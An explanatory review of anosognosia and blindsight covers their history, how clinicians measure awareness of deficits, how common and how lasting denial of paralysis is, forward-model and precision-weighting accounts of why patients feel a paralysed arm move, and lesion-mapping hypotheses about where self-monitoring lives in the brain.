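# Anosognosia and blindsight: when ability and self-assessment come apart

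## Anosognosia, blindsight and the parts of a self-check

Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of a deficit that results from brain damage or disease. Someone with anosognosia may be unable to move one arm, to see, or to remember the morning, and still tell a doctor that nothing is wrong. Blindsight is much rarer and involves the opposite mistake. After damage to the first area of the brain's cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, some people respond correctly to things they report not seeing. In both conditions, competence and self-assessment, which usually agree, do not match. Competence is how well a person performs a task when somebody else measures it, and self-assessment is what the person reports, or shows by their choices, about that competence.

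In *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect*, Holé, Reilly and colleagues (2020) describe a man whose left side was paralysed after a stroke in the right half of his brain. He complained of nothing, though he could not understand why nobody helped him to get up and walk. When the doctor asked where his left hand was, he held out the right one, and he recognised the left as his own only after the doctor pointed at it insistently. When the doctor then asked whether he could move it, he grabbed it with his right hand and shook it.

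D.B., the best-known patient with blindsight, had lost part of his visual cortex and reported seeing nothing in the corresponding part of his visual field. The psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues flashed lights there and asked him to guess where each one had been, first by moving his eyes. According to *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account*, his eye movements matched the positions only weakly, but when he reached with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He also distinguished an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, at rates well above chance.

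Ability and report can combine in four ways:

| | Person reports the ability | Person reports lacking it |
|---|---|---|
| **Ability present** | Accurate self-assessment | Blindsight |
| **Ability absent** | Anosognosia for hemiplegia, Anton syndrome, denied memory loss | Accurate self-assessment, including anosodiaphoria |

Anosognosia for hemiplegia is denial or unawareness of paralysis on one side of the body. Anton syndrome is denial of blindness after damage to the visual part of the brain. People with anosodiaphoria admit their deficit but show no concern about it, so they count as accurate reporters, though the category doesn't fit them perfectly.

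Patients don't fit the table neatly. D.B.'s ability was partial, better than chance but nothing like normal sight. A person's self-assessment can also be inconsistent. A patient who denies hemiplegia may still stay in bed, which shows implicit awareness (behaviour that takes into account a deficit the person denies in words). *Anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Vocat, Staub and colleagues, 2010) also describes the reverse, patients who admit the paralysis and then act as if it did not exist.

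Each hemisphere of the brain controls the opposite side of the body, so a stroke on the right weakens the left arm and leg. The patch of damaged tissue is called a lesion. It may lie in the cortex, the brain's outer sheet of nerve cells, or in the white matter underneath, the bundles of fibres that link one area to another. If those fibres are destroyed, intact areas can no longer exchange signals, which is called a disconnection. The primary visual cortex, V1, is at the back of the brain, and each hemisphere's V1 serves the opposite half of the visual field. Damage to one side therefore causes blindness in half the field (hemianopia), and damage to both can cause complete blindness although the eyes still work. A second, evolutionarily older pathway runs from the eyes to the midbrain and can survive the loss of V1.

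### From Anton's patients to blindsight

Writers described anosognosia long before it had a name. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, cite a letter by Seneca about a woman who suddenly lost her sight, did not know it, and kept asking her keeper to take her out because the house was dark. According to Viader's *Un siècle après Babinski, faut-il toujours parler d'anosognosie ?*, von Monakow reported two blind patients who were unaware of their blindness in 1885, and Dejerine and Vialet reported a man in 1893 who could make out nothing at all but would not admit it.

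The most detailed early accounts came from Gabriel Anton, a neuropsychiatrist in Graz, in 1896 and 1898. Besides the unawareness of blindness that now carries his name, he described patients who were unaware of deafness, lost speech comprehension or hemiplegia, and wrote that they were mentally blind to their defects. He also noticed that some hemiplegic patients who did not know they were paralysed had lost the sense of movement in the limb. He did not try to explain the unawareness because he thought too little was known at the time.

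The neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced the word "anosognosia" on 11 June 1914, when he told the Neurological Society of Paris about two women with left hemiplegia who denied being paralysed. One of them had told him, "It is not as if I am paralyzed" (quoted in Langer and Bogousslavsky). In *Contribution to the study of the mental disorders in hemiplegia* (Babinski, 1914), he also proposed "anosodiaphoria" for the state of other patients, who knew about their paralysis but treated it as a trifling discomfort. He left out patients with marked intellectual decline, so that general confusion could not explain the denial. According to Viader, Babinski did not say in 1914 whether he thought the women were pretending; Langer and Bogousslavsky report that he eventually decided they were not. He also wondered whether only lesions of the right hemisphere produce the condition. Several colleagues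 in the audience remembered similar patients whom they had never written up, and Viader concludes that Babinski's contribution was less to discover the phenomenon than to recognise that it deserved its own name.

Blindsight came to notice through a rhesus monkey called Helen. Weiskrantz had surgically removed her V1, and for a year she seemed completely blind. His doctoral student Nicholas Humphrey reasoned that a frog sees with only the midbrain pathway, which Helen still had. In *Phenomenal consciousness* he recalls sitting with her and offering treats for any attempt to use her eyes. Within hours she was taking pieces of apple from his hand, and within a week she was reaching for a small flashing light.

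It is hard to ask a monkey what seeing is like, and the question became pressing only with human patients. In the 1970s Pöppel, Held and Frost tested people with damage to the back of the brain by showing them a light in a region where they insisted they saw nothing. Asked to guess where the light was and point to it, the patients pointed correctly. *A Scientific Approach to Conscious Experience, Introspection, and Unconscious Processing* credits them with the first demonstration and Weiskrantz's group with the name "blindsight". The neurologist George Riddoch had earlier described patients who detected moving things in a blind field.

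### Five parts of a self-check

Suppose someone reaches for a glass and misses. To know that they missed and be able to say so an hour later, they need an expectation that the hand will close on the glass, an incoming signal from sight, touch or the felt position of the arm, and a comparator that detects a mismatch between the two. They also need a stored record of what happened and of what usually happens, and they need to produce a report. Viader's essay includes a diagram of much the same chain, adapted from the psychologists Morris and Mograbi, with forgotten keys as the example. The information "I forgot my keys" comes in through the senses and is compared with a personal database containing "I don't usually forget my keys". Only after that comparison can the person explicitly know that something is wrong with their memory.

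These steps in a process need not each have a separate brain area, and several may fail together in a patient. Still, some syndromes show one step more plainly than others. Expectation matters most in denied paralysis, where some patients seem to mistake a movement they intended for one they made. Many accounts of this rely on a forward model, a process that predicts the sensory result of a movement from the command that starts it. Denied paralysis also shows the role of the comparator, when a patient watches the arm lie still and does not seem to register a mismatch. Anton syndrome shows the role of the incoming signal, which has stopped without the patient registering it. Denied memory loss depends on the stored record, since a person can notice a lapse and then forget it. Blindsight shows the role of the report, because the light guides the person's finger but is missing from what they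 say.

### Measuring awareness

Most clinical figures come from graded interviews, and the standard scale is the one Edoardo Bisiach and colleagues published in 1986. The examiner starts with a general question about the patient's complaints. A patient who mentions the paralysis in response scores 0. One who mentions it only when asked specifically about limb strength scores 1, one who acknowledges it only after the examiner demonstrates it scores 2, and one who never acknowledges it scores 3. Vocat and colleagues, like many others, count scores of 2 and 3 as anosognosia.

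Later interviews follow the same pattern with more questions. In the one by Anna Berti and colleagues, the examiner holds out a hand, asks the patient to touch it with the left hand, and then asks, "Have you done it?" According to *The affective modulation of motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, a patient who denies the paralysis but admits missing the hand scores 1, and one who denies both scores 2. Todd Feinberg's scale has ten items, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Researchers have also adapted the Bisiach scale to memory, using a story that the patient tries and fails to recall as the demonstration.

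Interviews are quick and work at the bedside, but Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, list several problems with them. A patient who has been asked the questions a few times may learn the expected answers and pass as aware. A fully aware patient may not mention the paralysis because pain bothers them more. Symptoms also fluctuate, so a patient who answers sensibly now may deny everything a few minutes later. Scoring takes judgement too. One of Holé and colleagues' patients said only after insistent questioning that her arm moved badly, "but anyway I'm not left-handed". They describe her as anosodiaphoric and give her a 2, but the wording of the scale might equally have supported a 1, which is on the other side of the usual cut-off.

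The interviews also require language, which left-hemisphere strokes often impair. The VATA-m, a picture test from 2009, avoids much of this problem. Patients look at drawings of eight actions that need both hands and four that need both legs, and rate on a four-point visual scale how well they could do each one now. A caregiver rates the patient on the same items, and the test score is the difference between the two totals. Patients who score below 3.8 count as aware, and those who score above 16 as severely unaware. Extra drawings of one-handed and impossible actions identify patients who are answering at random. On this test, 40% of 33 patients with left-hemisphere damage showed signs of anosognosia. The interviews may therefore account for some of the apparent rarity of the condition after left-sided strokes, although Vocat and colleagues note that denial is also more common when doctors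 anaesthetise the right hemisphere than when they anaesthetise the left.

A discrepancy score depends on the caregiver's rating, which can also be wrong, and it doesn't show why the patient's rating is off. In the errand choice test, from Gianna Cocchini and colleagues, people choose which of two everyday tasks would be easier, one that needs one hand or one that needs two. Of 73 brain-damaged patients, 31% misjudged how difficult the tasks would be for them, though they judged the complexity of the actions as well as healthy people did. Some patients did badly on this test but not on the VATA-m, and others did badly only on the VATA-m.

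The informant can also be a clinician who watches the patient attempt a task. Vocat and colleagues asked stroke patients to rate from 0 to 10 how well they could drink from a glass, comb their hair, applaud and open a bottle. Patients gave ratings before trying, just after, and fifteen minutes later. Three days after the stroke, their ratings for tasks involving the paralysed arm were 2.74 points above the clinician's before the attempt and 2.19 points above just after it, so failing closed only a small part of the gap. None of them overrated the healthy right hand.

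Researchers measure ability in blindsight with forced choice, which doesn't rely on what people say they can see. The subject must pick one of several answers, even if only guessing. *Rehabilitation of homonymous hemianopia* lists abilities that such tests have found in blind fields, including the ability to detect and locate stimuli and to respond to shape and even facial expression. Forced choice alone doesn't show whether the subject experienced the stimulus, so Weiskrantz added what he called commentary keys. *A little history goes a long way* describes how the patient pressed a key after each forced answer to indicate whether he had seen the stimulus.

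A yes-or-no key can miss faint awareness. People differ in their criterion, which is how strong the internal evidence must be before they say "yes, I saw it", and a cautious person with a faint impression will press "no". Some patients report an awareness that is not visual, and *Unconscious knowledge* separates this type II blindsight from type I, in which the person reports no awareness of any kind. Researchers still dispute whether any blindsight is vision without consciousness or whether it is severely degraded conscious vision, a question Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) raise in *Seeing without Seeing?*.

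### How common denial of paralysis is, and how it fades

Published rates of anosognosia for hemiplegia after right-hemisphere damage range from 15% to 54.1%, according to Beccherle and colleagues. Hulbig (2026), in *The neurological implications of metacognition*, gives 10 to 18% for acute stroke patients with weakness on one side. This wide spread reflects differences in method more than differences between patients. The study by Vocat and colleagues is useful because it allows a comparison of methods within one group.

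They screened 337 people with a first stroke in the right hemisphere at the university hospitals of Lausanne and Geneva and recruited the 58 who had a weak left arm and could go through the tests. They examined them at three points:

| | About 3 days | About 1 week | About 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients examined | 50 | 44 | 19 |
| Bisiach score 0 | 50% | 57% | 89% |
| Score 1 | 18% | 25% | 6% |
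| Score 2 | 14% | 11% | 0% |
| Score 3 | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Anosognosia (2 or 3) | 32% | 18% | 5% |
| Anosodiaphoria | 44% | 36% | 21% |
| Mean arm weakness (0 to 4) | 2.84 | 2.55 | 1.16 |

Three days after a stroke, the proportion of patients counted as unaware of their paralysis depends on the measure. It is 18% if only those who never acknowledged the paralysis are counted, 32% with the usual cut-off, 44% if any sign of unawareness on a version of Feinberg's scale counts, and 50% if any score above 0 on Bisiach's scale counts. When patients had to predict their own performance with the affected arm, 69% overestimated it. The date of the examination matters nearly as much. Using the same scale and cut-off, a team that examined its patients a week after the stroke would report a little over half the rate it would have found at three days.

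In that first week, denial fell by almost half while average weakness hardly changed, so patients do not seem to have regained awareness because their arms got better. This comparison calls for some caution because the groups were not identical. Of the first 50 patients, 14 could not be seen at one week, for clinical reasons, and eight new ones had joined. By six months the arm had improved as well, and the 5% is a single person, or one in 14 of the patients whose strength had not returned. The study also excluded people with major confusion, who may well be among the least aware, so the early figures are probably too low for right-hemisphere strokes as a whole. The study did not cover left-hemisphere strokes.

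Denial may be even more common in the first hours. At the three-day examination, Vocat and colleagues asked patients to describe how the stroke had begun, and only 35% could do so adequately. One said he had had difficulty walking, though witnesses had seen him fall to the ground. Almost two-thirds had not thought of a neurological cause, and many had not thought of calling for help. But the patients gave these accounts days later, with recent brain damage, so poor memory of the event could be mistaken for poor awareness at the time. Indifference to the paralysis (anosodiaphoria) lasts longer than denial. At six months, about one in five patients still showed it, while one still denied the paralysis.

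## Comparing intended with actual movement: why some patients deny paralysis

Some patients with anosognosia for hemiplegia not only deny that an arm is weak but, when a doctor asks them to raise it, report that they have just done so, while the arm lies still in front of them. An explanation of their denial therefore has to cover both why they fail to notice that the arm did not move and why they felt as if it had. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* treats the feeling of having moved as a separate, "positive" component, which a failure to notice errors does not by itself explain.

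### How people monitor their own movements

Most current explanations borrow a model of how healthy people control their limbs. Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002), in *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, illustrate it with somebody picking up a cup. The steps run roughly as follows:

1. The person forms an intention to grasp the cup and lift it without dropping it, and is aware of this goal.
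2. The brain converts the goal into motor commands, including fine adjustments of grip and speed that the person knows nothing about.
3. A copy of the command (the efference copy) goes to the forward model, which calculates where the hand will be and what the movement should feel like.
4. The hand moves, and sensory feedback returns from the skin, muscles and eyes.
5. The comparator sets the predicted sensations against the actual ones. The difference between them is the prediction error.
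6. The person feels that they have moved their hand.

The brain also uses the forward model before the hand moves. It compares the predicted outcome with the goal and can correct the command without waiting for feedback. Denial of paralysis mainly involves the later comparison in step 5.

Much of the felt movement in step 6 seems to come from the prediction in step 3 rather than the feedback in step 4. Blakemore and colleagues cite an experiment by Benjamin Libet in which people reported starting to move about 80 milliseconds before the hand moved, which is too early for any feedback. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* describes a related result from Haggard and Magno, who disturbed the motor cortex with a single magnetic pulse. The pulse delayed the hand's movement considerably but barely changed when people thought they had moved. In *Abnormalities in the awareness and control of action*,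 Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert (2000) therefore attribute awareness of the limbs both to signals from the skin and muscles and to the stream of commands already issued.

Some amputees can feel their missing limb move. They typically feel able to move it immediately after the amputation, but often lose this ability later. Blakemore and colleagues suggest that the forward model gradually stops predicting movement because the commands never produce any. A limb that was paralysed before the amputation usually leaves a paralysed phantom. Amputees know the limb is gone, however vivid the phantom, so a false feeling of movement doesn't on its own produce denial.

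### What healthy people fail to notice

Healthy people also notice little of what their limbs actually do. Blakemore and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which Fourneret and Jeannerod asked people to draw a straight line on a computer screen without seeing their arm or hand. The experimenters distorted the feedback so that people had to move their hand in a path that was far from straight to produce a straight line on the screen. People succeeded, but their verbal reports indicated that they didn't know their hand had deviated.

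Other experiments gave similar results. When Goodale and colleagues shifted a target by several degrees during an eye movement, people didn't see the shift but still redirected their hand to the new position. Castiello and colleagues found that people began correcting for a target's jump more than 200 milliseconds before they became aware of it. In another experiment, people used their left hand to move a robotic arm, which made a second arm brush foam across their right palm. Delaying the second arm by up to 300 milliseconds made the touch feel more ticklish, because the forward model could no longer predict and cancel it, but nobody noticed the delay.

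It makes sense for the comparator to ignore small errors, because feedback is noisy and arrives late, and a person who consciously registered every discrepancy would be overwhelmed. On this view, a person becomes aware of an error only when it exceeds some threshold, which a brain injury could raise. Preston and Newport (2014), in *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error*, tested the idea on healthy people and found that practice with unreliable visual feedback made them worse at detecting errors in their own movements.

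Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, describe the denial of paralysis as an exaggerated form of this normal blindness to error. The comparison is limited, because Fourneret and Jeannerod's participants achieved their goal and missed only an error in how they moved. A paralysed patient fails to notice that the limb has not moved at all, even though the goal, such as picking up a cup, has not been achieved.

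### Where the monitoring could break

The neurologist Kenneth Heilman's feed-forward hypothesis places the fault at the first step, the intention to move. If the patient never forms an intention to move the left arm, there is no command and no prediction. The comparator works normally, but it has no predicted movement to compare with the motionless arm, so it detects no mismatch and the patient never discovers the paralysis. Such a patient should feel nothing in particular when asked to move. They might deny being paralysed, but it is hard to see why they would report a movement they neither intended nor felt.

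Frith and colleagues assume that the patient can still intend to move the paralysed arm. The patient issues a command, the forward model predicts a movement, and the patient has the normal experience of having started one. The patient then gets no evidence that the arm stayed still, perhaps because the stroke damaged the brain areas that receive it or because the patient neglects signals from the left side. The patient should therefore feel the arm move, and should notice the error if given good feedback that gets through.

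Anna Berti and her colleagues agree that the intention survives, but they think the damage is in the comparator itself. Feedback may arrive intact, and the patient still can't use it to correct the prediction. On their account, a patient with normal sensation in the arm could feel as if it were moving while it lay still. They also rule out neglect as a cause.

The remaining possibility is that the brain receives the feedback and compares it with the intended movement, but gives the result too little weight. Fotopoulou, in *Time to get rid of the 'Modular' in neuropsychology*, develops this idea from predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to revise its predictions. How much an error changes a prediction depends on the error's precision, which is how reliable the brain takes the signal to be. Parr, Rees and Friston (2018), in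 *Computational Neuropsychology and Bayesian Inference*, compare precision to the gain on the error signal, which goes down when the signal is noisy and up when it is reliable.

A weighted average is a simple way to write this down:

perceived movement = (Wp × predicted + Ws × sensed) / (Wp + Ws)

Wp is the weight on the prediction and Ws is the weight on sensation. Suppose a patient tries to move a paralysed hand 10 cm. The predicted movement is 10 cm, the sensed movement is 0 cm, and Wp is 1. These numbers are illustrative and were not measured in patients.

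| Weight on sensation (Ws) | Calculation | Perceived movement |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 / 10 | 1 cm |
| 1 | 10 / 2 | 5 cm |
| 0.25 | 10 / 1.25 | 8 cm |
| 0 | 10 / 1 | 10 cm |

With a weight of 9, the patient feels almost no movement, which is nearly correct. With a weight of 0.25, they feel most of a movement that never happened. The formula can also be written as the prediction plus the prediction error multiplied by Ws / (Wp + Ws). The error is 10 cm in every row of the table, while this fraction falls from nine-tenths to zero. So the comparator could calculate the mismatch correctly and the patient could still feel the arm move.

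The formula also shows how the other accounts differ. In Heilman's account, the predicted movement is 0, so the perceived movement is 0 whatever the weights, and the patient has no illusion of moving. In Frith and colleagues' account, the patient gets no usable feedback from the arm, so the weight on sensation is 0 and the patient feels the arm move the full 10 cm. In Berti's account, the feedback is available, but damage to the comparator has the same effect. Distinguishing the last two accounts requires knowing whether the patient's senses were providing evidence that the arm had not moved.

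Only the ratio of the weights matters. A weight of 4 on the prediction and 1 on sensation also gives 8 cm, so an unusually strong expectation could do the same work as unusually weak feedback. Fotopoulou's account allows for both. She lists five kinds of disruption, which may combine differently in different patients:

- The patient can no longer test the state of the arm by moving it.
- The signals that carry prediction errors are weak or absent.
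- Damage to the brain's limbic areas interferes with learning from errors.
- Loss of the chemical messenger dopamine upsets the setting of precision.
- The patient's expectations were particularly resistant to change even before the stroke.

She calls the model speculative and says it still needs proper computational modelling and testing.

### Do patients try to move?

Researchers can test Heilman's hypothesis by looking for signs that a patient is trying to move the paralysed arm. The chest muscles that draw the arms inwards can show this because each receives commands from both halves of the brain. When a healthy person moves either arm, the muscles on both sides contract. The same should happen when a patient tries to move a paralysed arm.

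Jenkinson and Fotopoulou review a 1994 study in which Gold, Adair, Jacobs and Heilman asked one patient with anosognosia and several comparison participants to squeeze a grip-strength meter with each hand. The comparison participants' chest muscles contracted on both sides, whichever hand they used. The patient's chest muscles contracted on both sides when he squeezed with his good hand, but on neither side when he was asked to squeeze with the weak one. This is what Heilman's hypothesis predicts. Berti and colleagues objected that the clinical description suggests he could still squeeze with the weak hand, in which case he was not fully paralysed and it was debatable whether he had anosognosia for hemiplegia at all.

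Later recordings suggested instead that patients who deny their paralysis still intend to move. In 1995 Hildebrandt and Zieger tested a 59-year-old woman who denied her left-sided paralysis after a large right-hemisphere haemorrhage. When they asked her to imagine moving or to do tasks with the paralysed hand, the electrical activity of the muscles and skin on that side changed. In 2007 Berti's group recorded from the upper trapezius, a muscle that runs from the neck to the shoulder, in one patient with anosognosia, one paralysed patient without it and one healthy person. All three activated the left muscle when asked to reach with the left arm, and the patient with anosognosia was visibly trying. An intact intention is consistent with Frith's, Berti's and Fotopoulou's accounts, but it doesn't explain the denial, because the patient who knew she was paralysed also tried to reach.

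Some evidence still fits Heilman's account. Adair and colleagues studied four people who became unaware of their paralysis when one half of the brain was briefly anaesthetised before epilepsy surgery. Three became more aware of it once they tried to move the arm, and the fourth became aware only when they also saw the result. Cocchini, Beschin and Della Sala described a similar effect in N.S., a 27-year-old man who still denied his paralysis more than a year after a severe head injury. When they asked him to lift his left arm and leg, he strained hard, failed, and said, "oh, dear me, it's not moving", but this awareness did not last.

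If trying to move is enough to reveal the paralysis, then the comparator in these people was probably working and had no intention to compare with the actual movement. But N.S. could form an intention when asked, so at most he had stopped forming intentions spontaneously. The cases are also unusual, since one group had temporary anaesthesia, N.S. had injuries to both frontal lobes, and none of them had an ordinary stroke. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou regard the evidence from muscles and attempted movements as inconclusive because the samples are tiny and a muscle twitch is only an indirect sign of an intention.

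Jenkinson, Edelstyn and Ellis (2009) tried to measure movement planning directly. They showed people pictures of a handle, painted half pink and half yellow, at various angles, and asked which half their thumb would touch if they grasped it. They then compared the answers with real grips, inferring how a paralysed hand would have gripped from the mirror-image grip of the good hand. The eight patients with anosognosia were right about the paralysed hand around 80% of the time, no different from ten paralysed patients without anosognosia, though both groups did worse than 22 healthy people. This again counts against Heilman's theory, at least if imagining a grip uses the same processes as planning one. Like the muscle recordings, it doesn't explain why only one group denied being paralysed.

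### A false hand that stayed still

Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues studied the illusion of movement directly in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness* (2008). As Jenkinson and Fotopoulou recount it, they tested eight patients with left-sided paralysis after right-hemisphere strokes, four with anosognosia and four without. Each patient looked at a realistic rubber left hand, which they took to be their own. The experimenters could move the hand or keep it still regardless of what the patient was doing.

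Before each trial, the patient expected to move the hand, expected the experimenter to move it, or expected no movement. Afterwards the experimenter asked, "Did your left hand move?" In the crucial trials the rubber hand stayed still. Patients with anosognosia were more likely to say that it had moved if they had intended to move it themselves. When they had expected the experimenter to move it, they could admit that it hadn't moved. Patients without anosognosia did not claim that the still hand had moved, whatever they had intended.

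This result is hard to reconcile with Heilman's account, because the false reports depended on an intention to move. It also rules out some simpler explanations. Patients who failed to see the left side of space, or who said yes to everything, would have made the same mistake when the experimenter was supposed to move the hand. So would patients who had general difficulty noticing anything that contradicted their expectations, as the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran had proposed. The patients in this study could evidently see when the hand was still, so Frith and colleagues' suggestion that contrary evidence is missing does not fit well here, at least for vision.

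Berti's damaged comparator and Fotopoulou's underweighted feedback are both still possible. If the formula gives sensation the same low weight in both cases, a patient who issues a command predicts 10 cm of movement and feels most of it, while a patient who is waiting for someone else to move the hand issues no command, predicts no movement and feels none. But the patients did expect the hand to move when the experimenter was going to move it, and this expectation did not mislead them in the same way. A theory in which expectations in general outweigh the senses would have to explain why a prediction based on one's own command has so much more influence. Parr and colleagues offer a possible reason, arguing that people normally reduce the precision of sensation during their own actions because evidence that the limb is not yet moving would otherwise interfere with starting. If so, the weight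 on sensation may be lowest when the patient tries to move.

### Drawing lines with one hand and circles with the other

When healthy people draw straight lines with one hand and circles with the other, the lines become oval. Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues used this interference in *'Moving' a paralysed hand* (2012) to test whether patients who deny paralysis plan movements for the paralysed hand. If they do, the plan should distort the lines the good hand draws.

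The researchers tested three patients with anosognosia, five who were paralysed but aware of it, ten healthy people, and two patients with motor neglect, who have normal strength in the left hand but hardly use it. Everyone was blindfolded and drew vertical lines with the right hand on a tablet for 12 seconds at a time. In one condition they drew only the lines. In another they were also asked to draw circles with the left hand, and in a third they drew the lines while only imagining drawing the circles. Each person did six trials per condition. They measured how far the right hand's path deviated from a vertical line.

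The instruction to draw circles made the lines more oval in the healthy people (P = 0.001) and in the patients with anosognosia (P = 0.004), whose left hands didn't move at all. The effect was similar in size in the two groups, and statistically significant in each of the three patients with anosognosia separately. The patients who knew they were paralysed showed no effect (P = 0.9), nor did either patient with motor neglect. Imagining the circles had no significant effect in any group, so the patients with anosognosia must have been doing more than picturing the movement. They rated their left hand's drawing 3, 4 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, while the examiner rated it 0 each time.

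These figures are the best evidence that the intention to move is intact in at least some patients, since a person can't easily fake a distortion in the other hand. They make Heilman's hypothesis untenable for these three patients, but they don't distinguish between the remaining accounts. Garbarini and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that the motor plan causes the feeling of movement. The three patients may also be unrepresentative, because they were tested 28 to 62 days after their strokes, when many others would have stopped denying their paralysis.

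Garbarini and colleagues suggest that the aware patients didn't show the effect because they had been paralysed long enough to learn that commands to the left hand produce nothing, as amputees with a frozen phantom seem to have done. But they were tested 25 to 60 days after their strokes, about as long as the others, so time alone can't be the difference. Perhaps patients can learn from the errors only if they register them. The aware patients would then have stopped predicting movement, while the patients with anosognosia, who discounted every failure, would have gone on predicting it. The aware patients may also not have bothered to try with a hand they knew was useless, in which case the missing plan is a consequence of their awareness and does little to explain how they became aware.

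### Why most paralysed patients do not deny it

All accounts that rely on poor feedback face the same objection. Strokes that paralyse an arm often also damage sensation in it, yet most people who have these strokes know that they are paralysed. Hulbig estimates that a large majority are aware of their paralysis even in the acute phase, and some of them have lost as much feeling as the patients who deny being paralysed.

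Garbarini and colleagues tested touch and the sense of limb position in every patient. C.I., who denied being paralyzed, had severe loss of both. A.B., who also denied it, had no measurable loss of either, yet rated the motionless left hand's drawing 3 out of 4. C.G., who was aware of the paralysis, had moderate loss of both in the arm and leg. Sensory loss is therefore neither necessary for denial nor enough to cause it. Bedside tests are crude, and a patient who can tell which way a doctor has bent a finger may still have trouble detecting that a hand has failed to move. Even so, A.B.'s denial is hard to explain if the problem is that no feedback arrives from the limb.

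Fotopoulou accepts that no single sensory deficit is necessary for denial. But she argues that researchers dismissed sensory loss too quickly because some patients have sensory loss without denial, or denial without sensory loss. Severe or combined losses may produce denial in some patients, while others have a different mixture of disruptions. Parr and colleagues concede that paralysis and weak sensory evidence are not enough to produce denial. They propose an additional disconnection between the motor system and the signals that convey what it feels like to move a limb, and they suspect damage around the insula, a region folded inside the side of the brain.

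Precision also gives a more direct reply, because a patient can have a sensation but give it little weight. Two patients might do equally well on a test of touch yet differ in how far touch can correct their predictions. A.B. would then be receiving signals but giving them too little weight to correct the prediction, while C.G. would be giving weaker signals enough weight to do so. An aware patient who has stopped predicting movement needs even less sensory information, because with a prediction of 0 cm the formula gives 0 cm at any weight.

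The reply is coherent but has barely been tested. If the only evidence that a patient gives sensation a low weight is the denial itself, the weight explains nothing. Researchers would need to estimate the weight separately, for example by varying how reliable the visual feedback is and measuring how far each patient's reports shift, and then see whether the estimate predicts who denies the paralysis. Patients with a damaged comparator should not respond even to very clear feedback, while patients who give sensation a low weight should respond if the feedback is clear enough. The fourth patient in Adair and colleagues' study, who recognised the paralysis only after seeing the failed attempt, behaved more like someone with a low weight, but that was one person under anaesthetic.

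## Whether the brain's monitor shares tissue with the function it checks

Accounts of denied paralysis that rely on a comparator leave open where in the brain the comparator is. It could be part of the motor system, so that a stroke that paralyses an arm can also remove the ability to notice the paralysis. It could be somewhere else and check sight, speech and memory as well as movement. Or it could have survived the stroke but stopped receiving signals from the motor system. These possibilities predict different patterns of denial and different damage on brain scans.

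### Three hypotheses

On the shared-network hypothesis, the brain checks each function with parts of the network that carries it out. Elkhonon Goldberg and William Barr made an argument of this kind in 1991, reasoning that any error check needs a standard for comparison. To notice that they have said the wrong word, speakers need to know what the right one sounds like. If brain damage destroys that knowledge, they will make mistakes and have nothing to compare them with. Goldberg and Barr's example was fluent jargon aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows damage towards the back of the left hemisphere. People with it speak at a normal pace and with normal intonation, but use so many wrong or invented words that listeners can't follow them. In a 1989 review, McGlynn and Schacter observed that aphasic patients often don't know that their speech lacks coherence and meaning.

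The argument can be tested by checking whether patients notice the same mistakes in other people's speech. Someone who has lost the standard for a word should miss them, while someone who has only stopped listening to themselves should catch them. The argument fits paralysis less well than jargon. In Garbarini's drawing experiment, patients who denied their paralysis still planned circles for the paralysed hand, so they had kept a standard of what the hand should do, and something else must have gone wrong.

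In Daniel Schacter's DICE model (Dissociable Interactions and Conscious Experience), separate modules handle functions such as language, space and memory, and each sends its results to a single central system for conscious awareness. A person becomes aware of a result only when it reaches this system. Damage to the system itself should therefore make people unaware of all their deficits. A lesion that cuts the link from just one module should make them unaware of only that module's failures.

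The disconnection hypothesis also proposes a cut link but doesn't require a single central system. It holds that the monitor still works, wherever it is, but the stroke has destroyed the fibres that supply it with information.

| Hypothesis | Expected damage in patients who deny a deficit | What they should be unaware of |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network | The network that performs the impaired function | Failures of that function |
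| Damaged central system | The same region, whatever the deficit | All their deficits |
| Disconnection | Fibres between the function and an intact monitor | Failures of the functions that are cut off |

Bedside examinations are evidence against a damaged central system as the cause of unawareness, at least for most patients. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, describes how Jehkonen and colleagues examined 57 people with recent right-hemisphere strokes and asked them about weakness and about neglect, a failure to attend to one side of space, usually the left. Ten knew about their weakness but not their neglect, and two knew about their neglect but not their weakness. Heilman, Barrett and Adair (1998), in *Possible mechanisms of anosognosia*, use the same kind of pattern to argue against the idea that denial is a psychological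 defence, which would not explain why a patient denies one disability and admits another that is just as bad. But a shared network and a disconnection both predict selective denial, so researchers have turned to brain scans to distinguish them.

### Premotor cortex or insula

In lesion mapping, researchers trace the damage on each patient's scan and fit the tracing to a standard brain divided into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they test whether damage is more common in patients who deny their paralysis than in patients who admit it. Both groups are paralysed, so the damage that causes paralysis should be about equally common in each.

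Lesion mapping can support the shared-network hypothesis only if paralysis and monitoring depend on different parts of the same network. That is plausible, because a break anywhere on the path from the motor cortex to the spinal cord is enough to paralyse an arm. A stroke low on the path would leave the areas that plan movements intact, so the patient should remain aware of the paralysis, whereas a stroke that also damaged the planning areas should produce denial.

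Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Shared cortical anatomy for motor awareness and motor control* that the brain may monitor a function within the same cortical network that carries it out. They studied 30 people with left-sided paralysis after right-hemisphere damage and compared 17 who had neglect and denied the paralysis with 12 who had neglect and admitted it. Denial was associated with damage to areas involved in programming movements, particularly premotor areas 6 and 44, as well as to the primary motor area and the cortex that receives signals from the skin and muscles.

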